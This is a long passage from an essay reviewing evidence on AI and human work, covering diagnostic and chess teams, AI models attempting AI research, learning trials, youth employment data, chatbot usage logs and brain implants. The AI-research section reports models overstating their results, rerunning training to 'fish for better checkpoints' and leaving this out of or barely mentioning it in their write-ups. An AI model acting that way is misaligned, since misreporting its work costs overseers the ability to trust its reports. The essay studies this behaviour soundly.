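*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither of the later trials showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone, but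 failing to find a difference does not prove that the physicians added nothing, particularly in small trials.

### Chess teams

Chess is the usual example of a partnership in which the human contribution shrank. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of players and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than chess skill or computing power.

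Chess programs kept improving, and the best now beat any human easily. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and spend days on a move, nearly every game ends in a draw. Many people take this as evidence that a human partner no longer adds anything.

Any exact year for the end of the human advantage is a guess, though it is much more certain that the advantage ended. Freestyle teams chose their own hardware, programs and opening preparation, so a team might beat a lone program because it had a faster computer. To find the year, someone would have had to test the same program on the same hardware, with and without a human partner, every year. The draws do not settle the question either, because a small human contribution might not have changed the result. The 2005 result suggests that people still helped at that time.

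The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary doctor. Suppose the AI improves until it is right about 95 of the 100 patients, and the doctor alone would be right about only 2 of the 5 it gets wrong. Only the AI would be right about 27 of the patients. Even if the doctor corrects both errors, the pair beats the AI only if she wrongly overrules it at most once among those 27. She could therefore go from improving the AI's results to worsening them, even though her own skill hasn't changed.

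### Research without people

The opposite experiment removes the person and measures what the AI can do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports one by Epoch AI on AI research, the work on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It is a form of "post-training", the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Two AI models that had never seen the paper on this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique that would improve on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

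On a generous reading, Sol's technique produced 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for time and excluding gains from outside the rules of the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone using this research would have had to check all of it, so people still had something to contribute.

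Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models evidently had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

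AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the paper's own authors rejected the results in both cases. AI does better when the procedure is already known. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose the settings and chips for training a smaller model and to run the job.

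Epoch's experiment is a hard test because it compares the models with a human method that was good enough to publish, and many human researchers with the same budget would have failed to find anything as good. It also covers only one problem. It gives good reason to doubt that these models could replace AI researchers, but much less reason to doubt that their successors could, since Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

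### Learning and skill

A person can check AI's work only if they know enough to spot its mistakes. Several randomised trials have tested whether people who rely on AI still gain that knowledge.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students learning mathematics. According to PsyPost, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version given instructions meant to protect learning, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI.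 The tutoring version avoided most of this harm, but its larger practice gains did not carry over to work without AI, so success with AI is a poor measure of what someone has learned.

Tutoring platforms that use generative AI can also improve learning, according to a Brookings summary of four recent randomised trials. The harm in the Turkish trial came from letting students use AI to get answers without working them out.

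The best-known trial with adults, reported in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), concerns programming. Earlier studies of AI coding tools mostly measured speed, and their results conflicted. The paper cites one in which developers finished a task 55.5 per cent faster with AI and another in which AI slowed experts down. In the new trial, carried out at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

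The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. They scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the averages Anthropic gives, 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, are 17 points apart. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for supervising AI. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

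How people used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose these approaches themselves, so those who wanted to understand the library might have scored well anyway.

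Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within 15 minutes. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used AI got 57 per cent right, and the others got 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak students with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers.

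A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the flaw by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap fell to 6 points, 71 per cent against 77, which was still statistically significant. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference could be chance. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a few minutes with AI makes people slightly worse at fractions, but weaker that it makes them give up. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, which may have made copying and skipping more tempting than at work.

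### Careers and later models

A quiz taken minutes after a coding task cannot show whether a programmer will be worse at the job in five years. The loss of knowledge might grow with every project, as Liu and colleagues fear, or people might learn the library properly the first time the AI can't solve a problem. Doctors have reportedly lost skill in clinics that use AI, but these reports are observational, so other causes are harder to rule out. The trials also provide little evidence about how years of such work affect motivation.

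A trial that followed junior programmers for five years would end with very different AI tools from those it began with. The Turkish students used GPT-4 and the programmers GPT-4o, both far weaker than the models of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code without step-by-step questions to reduce learning further, because composing questions makes people think. If they are right, better AI would leave fewer mistakes for people to catch but also make people less able to catch them. Experiments so far have measured these effects separately and over short periods. No one knows how fast the two would combine over a working life, and the answer may depend more on how employers train people than on the AI.

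## Employment records and observed use of AI

Payroll records can show whether firms end up employing fewer people, which an afternoon-long experiment cannot. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure" to AI, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help automate. It compares each group's headcount with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

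The study found no general loss of jobs. Employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap.

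The 19 per cent figure is the gap in young people's employment between exposed and other jobs, not the share who lost work to AI. If 100 young people are in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five switch from the first group to the second, the numbers become 95 and 105. That is a gap of nearly 10 per cent, though everyone still has a job. Such switching may explain some of the real gap but not all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by about 2 per cent while employment in every older age group grew.

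The young workers who already had exposed jobs mostly kept them. Since 2022, people have become less likely to leave or lose a job in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The employment gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed ones. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, although economic models of automation are mostly about wages. Pay may adjust more slowly than hiring, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

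Evidence from other countries is similar, but there is less of it. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that hiring of young people into permanent jobs had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found that hiring of young exposed workers fell in the United States and Britain.

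Call centres are one of the few whole industries in which jobs have declined. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent since December 2023, when it peaked after more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. This timing is most of the evidence that AI caused the decline, because a worldwide total has no comparison group.

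### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms often stop expanding, and a hiring freeze mostly hurts people who don't have a job yet. If exposed occupations were also more sensitive to interest rates, the records would look much as they do now even if AI had no effect on employment.

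Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and several others by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how young people's employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
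| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, and the gap kept widening long after they had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so the test could miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work.

Earlier over-hiring explains some of the decline but probably not most of it. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and The Globe and Mail reports that Amazon has described its own cuts as reversing excessive hiring in those years. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had undone that rise by about November 2022. A correction for over-hiring should have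 stopped there, but the decline continued for about another 17 points.

The adjustment for education is the hardest to interpret. It halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones, in which case the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI. But AI may also be especially good at work that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. These two effects are hard to separate because graduates also use AI most. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of workers with degrees had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 7 per cent of those with a high school education or less.

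Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at occupations in which fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the most exposed occupations still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

The role of remote work is more disputed. It may discourage firms from hiring beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and people can do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. They found that most of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records, and the effect of AI remained. They suspect the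 results differ because of the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

ADP's clients are also not typical of the American economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. At ADP's clients, it was 13.2 points over the same period. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because of changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Young people may also be finding work at new, small firms that the payroll sample misses.

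*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of their results, says that these estimates are not causal. There is strong evidence that young people have fallen behind in office jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible contributor, partly because the gap has kept growing as the other explanations weakened, but nobody yet knows whether it accounts for most of the gap or a small part.

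### How the measure of exposure changes the answer

Two Canadian studies used the same government survey and reached different conclusions. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, sorted jobs into three groups: those with low exposure to AI, those with high exposure where AI would probably assist the worker, and those with high exposure where it might replace the worker. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment grew by about 5 per cent among employees under 30 and by about 10 per cent among those aged 30 to 49. Within each age group, growth did not differ significantly with exposure.

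The Bank of Canada looked at how easily unemployed people found work. It used a score from 0 to 1 for each occupation's exposure to AI. The score takes account of legal and ethical limits, so judges score low even though AI could do much of their work. In 2015–19, an unemployed person from a fully exposed occupation was 2.2 percentage points less likely to find a job than one from an occupation with no exposure. By 2025 the difference was 13.9 points. No real occupation scores 0 or 1, so the Bank treats this difference as an upper limit. For two occupations 0.3 apart on the scale, the estimated difference is about 4 points in 2025, up from less than 1 in 2015–19. The rate at which people left or lost jobs barely differed with exposure in either period.

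These results can both be right. Total employment changes slowly because most people keep their jobs from one year to the next, so a sharp drop in hiring takes time to affect it. Mehdi and Frenette's groups are also very broad. Their most replaceable group includes retail salespeople, data entry clerks, accountants and software engineers. If firms stopped hiring junior engineers while shops took on more staff, the group's average might not move. The low-exposure group includes cashiers, who have had to compete with older kinds of machines. When Mehdi and Frenette looked at coding jobs alone, they found a pattern close to the American one, with gains concentrated among workers aged 30 to 49 while the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

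But the Bank's method compares 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so it could also attribute to AI the effects of the many other changes in between. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a Canadian report on youth unemployment, argues that a rapid rise in the number of temporary residents increased competition for the jobs young people usually do. A more recent Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little sign that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian businesses have been hiring less whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI.

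Surveys of firms don't rely on exposure scores, but they do depend on managers knowing the answers. Mehdi and Frenette report that 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI in 2024–25 and that about 6 per cent of those, or less than 1 per cent of all businesses, had cut jobs because of it. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 per cent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 per cent of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had already seen productivity gains. AI that has not yet made a firm more productive is unlikely to be doing much of its junior staff's work. The firm might still hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to do that work soon, and the French firms expected a moderate fall in employment over the next three years.

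### Sorting conversations into automation and augmentation

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, while usage logs record what people ask it to do. The best-known public logs are in the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers Anthropic's model Claude. Claude reads a sample of conversations, matches each one to a task on a US government list of occupational tasks, and labels how the person used it. The label is "automation" if the user hands over a whole task, or only passes back results, such as error messages, until the task is done. It is "augmentation" if the user works on something with Claude over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check work they have done. Some conversations fit neither label.

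Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined these labels with the payroll records. In occupations where the share of conversations labelled as automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds since 2022 was about 10 percentage points lower. With newer logs, up to the April 2026 release, the difference was about 8 points. A higher share of augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

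Researchers still cannot tell from a log alone whether a job survives. Suppose someone asks Claude to translate a contract and leaves with the result. The user may be a translator who will correct the draft and can now take on three times as many contracts, or a law firm that used to pay her for translations. Claude would label both conversations as automation. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. An accountant who asks Claude to check her spreadsheets is still doing the accounts, but if each set takes half as long, her employer needs half as many accountants unless clients want more work done. To know whether the job survived, researchers would have to link the conversation to the user's employer and find out how many people that employer would have hired without AI.

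The match between conversations and occupations is also imprecise. A student who asks for help with programming homework adds to the count for programmers, and the logs exclude people who use other companies' models.

### Research when AI supplies the ideas

Researchers sometimes describe exactly which work they did and which an AI did. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest ways to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that need a power grid. The paper gives a method that computer scientists had wanted for decades, one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they themselves verified, simplified and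 clarified them.

This is augmentation by the definition used here, but the AI replaced the researchers in finding the idea, which is the part computer scientists usually admire most. A usage log might record the request for a proof as automation and the rounds of simplification as augmentation, even though both were for the same paper. The paper also doesn't show how many researchers the field will need. If checking a proof takes a week and finding one used to take years, three people could publish far more than before, or a department could employ fewer researchers.

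Scientists' own reports suggest that work is piling up at the later stages of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise in this phase. But the survey relies on scientists' estimates of their own time, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. It also cannot show how long testing will remain a human job.

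### Skill and judgement in everyday use

The randomised trials of AI's effect on skill mostly tested beginners. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors doing colonoscopies in their ordinary jobs. Four clinics in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

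The study does not prove that AI made the doctors worse. The obvious explanation is that they had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it, but the clinics also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer growths to find. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that never adopted the AI, which would have helped rule out these other explanations. Its results are a good reason to run a longer trial with such a group.

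Unlike employment records, conversation logs can show whether people let AI make personal judgements for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude screen about 1.5 million of its own conversations with users for signs of "disempowerment". They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, accept Claude's verdict, and send a message that Claude wrote for them.

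Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even that rate would affect many of them. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others, so a company that trained its models only to please users could make the problem worse. The researchers could see only what people typed, however. Someone who asks for a verdict on a relationship may already have talked to friends and made up their mind, and the log usually ends before they decide whether to send the message.

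## Clinical trials of brain implants

People must still type or say what they want an AI model to do. A brain implant could remove that step, and some implant developers hope the devices will help humanity keep pace with AI. So far, trials have mostly enrolled people with severe paralysis or other serious illness, because only a large medical benefit can justify brain surgery. These trials are good evidence of how well an implant can restore a lost ability, but much weaker evidence of what it could add for someone who already talks and types normally.

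### How an implant turns attempted speech into text

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes T15, a man who was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. He has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but few people could understand his speech. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run from the grids through his skull to computers on a cart.

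When T15 tries to speak, neurons in this area still produce the commands for his mouth and throat, though his muscles barely respond. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. A computer counts how often the voltage drops sharply past a threshold, which usually means that a nearby neuron has fired. It also measures the strength of the signal in the frequency range of these spikes. Two measurements from each of the 256 electrodes give 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

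Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that T15 is trying to say each of the 39 phonemes, the distinct sounds of American English. Language models then search for the most probable sequence of words from a 125,000-word vocabulary.

Suppose T15 tries to say "It's cold, bring my coat." The sounds K and G need almost the same tongue movement, so the network might give odds of 55 to 45 for "goat" over "coat". If the language model assigns "coat" 20 times the probability of "goat" in that sentence, the combined odds are 45 × 20 to 55 × 1, or about 16 to 1 for "coat". This step corrects many errors in reading the brain, but it would produce the wrong word if he meant "goat".

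The words appear on a screen as he speaks. When he finishes, the computer reprocesses the whole sentence, typically in just under two seconds. He can then correct it, rate its accuracy, and have a synthetic voice modelled on his old one read it aloud.

### Nearly two years of home use

T15 used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, on 444 of 653 days. His carers needed about 20 minutes to connect him each day, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without help. He produced 183,060 sentences containing 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed about 7 words a minute through an expert interpreter and about 6 with a head-controlled mouse. He now writes his own emails, joins video calls and holds a full-time job.

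T15 rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. The system got 53 per cent exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent himself, and 26 per cent were mostly correct. He counted a sentence as mostly correct if at least about two-thirds of its words were right. One of these read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". The researchers could not check his ratings because only he knew what he had meant to say.

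In tests where he read sentences from a screen, accuracy reached 99.2 per cent, but not at his everyday speed. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed words silently, which he found less tiring and came to prefer, it was 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute.

T15 can also move a computer cursor by imagining hand movements. Card and colleagues tested this with a grid of 196 squares, where each correct choice conveys about 7.6 bits. T15 averaged 2.9 bits per second, or about one correct choice every 2.6 seconds after subtracting mistakes. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached only 0.8 bits per second on the same grid. On a grid with larger squares, however, he was faster with the eye tracker, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 with the implant.

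The signals stayed strong for more than 19 months, which removes one common worry about such electrodes. But the result comes from one man with one disease, so nobody knows how many other patients would do as well. The cart also keeps him at home.

Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* describes a 2026 study in which Justin Jude and colleagues tested a brain implant for typing. Each letter on an ordinary keyboard layout corresponds to a finger and a direction, and the user types it by attempting that movement. One participant had ALS and the other a spinal cord injury. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, and needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the device. This kind of typing could help people who find attempted speech too tiring, or who want to write without mouthing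 the words.

Larger trials are now starting. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Elon Musk's company Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial called LINK, which will collect the main evidence on safety and effectiveness that a regulator uses to decide whether a company may sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The FDA has not approved the implant itself (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Neuralink says more than 30 people have taken part in its earlier studies, but its announcement gave neither the size nor the length of the new trial. China may be further ahead, as its regulator approved an implant from Neuracle Technology for sale in March 2026, according to the website Live in the Future.

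### How much information a person can send

An implant's information transfer rate is the number of bits it reliably conveys per second. T15 communicates at 56 words per minute, or about 336 characters per minute if each word averages six characters, including the space. Because English text is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 5.6 bits per second. The true rate is somewhat lower because this estimate assumes that every word is correct.

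Treating all 125,000 words in the vocabulary as equally likely would instead give 17 bits per word, or about 16 bits per second for the same performance. Published rates for different implants are therefore hard to compare. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose measuring how much a decoder conveys relative to the words its user is likely to want. An implant with a 50-word vocabulary can look very accurate even though it may not cover most of what its user wants to say.

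Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people's behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, which is 10 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. Rates are similar when people take in information, which doesn't depend on finger speed. In a 2023 competition, a player studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Memory champions absorb between 5 and 18 bits per second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

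The table uses Zheng and Meister's count of five characters per word throughout, which lowers T15's rate slightly. The average typing speed comes from The New York Times (2024).

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant (best speed) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
| T15's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken English | 160 | 13 |

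T15 now communicates slightly faster than an average person types, but at about a third of the speed of ordinary speech. In 1993 Vinge thought that a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and T15 keeps a job while communicating at about a twentieth of that rate.

Neuralink's cursor results also fall short of what a healthy person can do. According to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from the fan site ElonX, the company's first patient reached almost 10 bits per second in its grid game. An employee with no implant scored 17.1 using an ordinary mouse, the best result at the company.

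### Objections to the limit of 10 bits per second

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. In 2025, he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Computer models of movement support their argument. In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, the minimum information needed to control a pointing arm ranged from about 68 to 310 bits per second, depending on how the model represented the muscles and their control.

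This is a good reason to build fast implants for people who want to control a robotic arm or their own paralysed limbs, but not to expect that implants will make anyone think or decide faster. Sauerbrei himself called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

The figure of 10 bits per second is also a rough average. Zheng and Meister's survey includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure is high because it counts sounds. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for sounds but about 13 for words, because words are easier to predict from context. The limit could therefore be several times higher than 10, but nothing in the survey suggests it is thousands of times higher.

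A more basic objection is that the measurements capture only what people express or later recall, and thoughts might run faster than anyone can report. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open question but expects strongly diminishing returns from faster implants. He distinguishes the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can identify from them, and the messages a person means to send. A word may become active in the brain because someone is reading it, remembering it or deciding not to say it. It counts as communication only if the person chooses to send it, and attention and working memory limit how fast they can choose.

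Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that they could decode sentences people only imagined saying, and could detect traces of some private inner speech, such as silent counting. They also tested ways to stop an implant from transmitting private speech, including a secret phrase that the user imagines to switch decoding on. An implant without such a barrier might transmit more bits per second, but some of its output would be speech the user never meant to share.

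### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

The implant company Paradromics advertises a much higher rate. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, by Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, reports averages of 202 and 230 bits per second from implants in two sheep. Paradromics' *Think Fast* says this rate is more than 20 times the performance first reported for systems like Neuralink's, and well above the roughly 40 bits per second of transcribed human speech.

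The researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of pure tones while 421 channels recorded activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. A neural network predicted each tone from the activity 10 to 60 milliseconds after it began. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between tones and predictions, which is how much each prediction reduces uncertainty about the tone. The information rate was highest when tones lasted about 10 milliseconds, or about 100 tones a second. At that speed, 200 bits per second is about 2 bits per tone, equivalent to identifying one of four equally likely tones without error.

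All of this information came from tones played to the sheep through a loudspeaker. The sheep did not choose the tones and did not need to understand or even attend to them. In Paradromics' demonstration, each letter of a text became a sequence of five tones, and a computer recovered the text from the sheep's brain activity. The comparison with Neuralink is misleading because Neuralink's figure depends on how fast a person can decide where to move a cursor and then move it. Paradromics warns that results on the benchmark "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

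The benchmark is still a useful test of the hardware. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate even though the number contains very little information. Spare capacity can also reduce errors and delays. The abstract of *SONIC*, the paper that introduces the benchmark, reports more than 100 bits per second with a total delay of 11 milliseconds. T15's words appeared at least 160 milliseconds after he attempted them, and a shorter delay would make a synthetic voice feel much more like his own.

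Angle runs Paradromics, but he agrees that people's thinking probably limits them more than their bodies do. He argues for high data rates because of what they would let people experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit, and a paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but in Angle's view most of the fun is in throwing it.

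### Devices that write into the brain

Implants can also send signals into the nervous system. The cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received, turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the hearing nerve. *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?* (2014) estimates that its users take in about 10 bits per second when recognising speech. Many of them can follow a conversation, but they generally find music and noisy rooms much harder than people with normal hearing do.

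Devices for sight have had less success. Zheng and Meister note that all the patients who received electrode arrays in the eye remained legally blind, and that the main companies went out of business, leaving patients with unsupported hardware. A later device did better in a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues published in 2025. Surgeons put a small light-powered chip under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read meaningfully more of an eye chart using glasses that magnify the image, though their vision was still far below normal.

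Research on memory comes closest to improving the mind itself. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps form new memories. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at a picture and later tried to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how cells in one part of the hippocampus responded to activity in another when a patient remembered correctly. They used these recordings to build a model that predicted the pattern of responses for a successful memory, then stimulated the responding cells in that pattern. Performance rose by about 35 per cent over each patient's baseline.

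That is a large effect, but later results have been less consistent. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues tried a related method on 14 patients, using patterns linked to particular kinds of image. Memory changed noticeably in only about a fifth of the cases they compared, sometimes for the worse. The timing and location of stimulation also matter. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only when brain activity suggested that a patient was about to forget a word, and recall improved by 15 per cent. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region regardless of brain activity, and their patients remembered less.

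All these patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the gains could be a partial repair of that damage. The tests lasted for minutes or hours, and nobody has shown that such stimulation helps a student learn more over a year, or that it works at all in a healthy brain.

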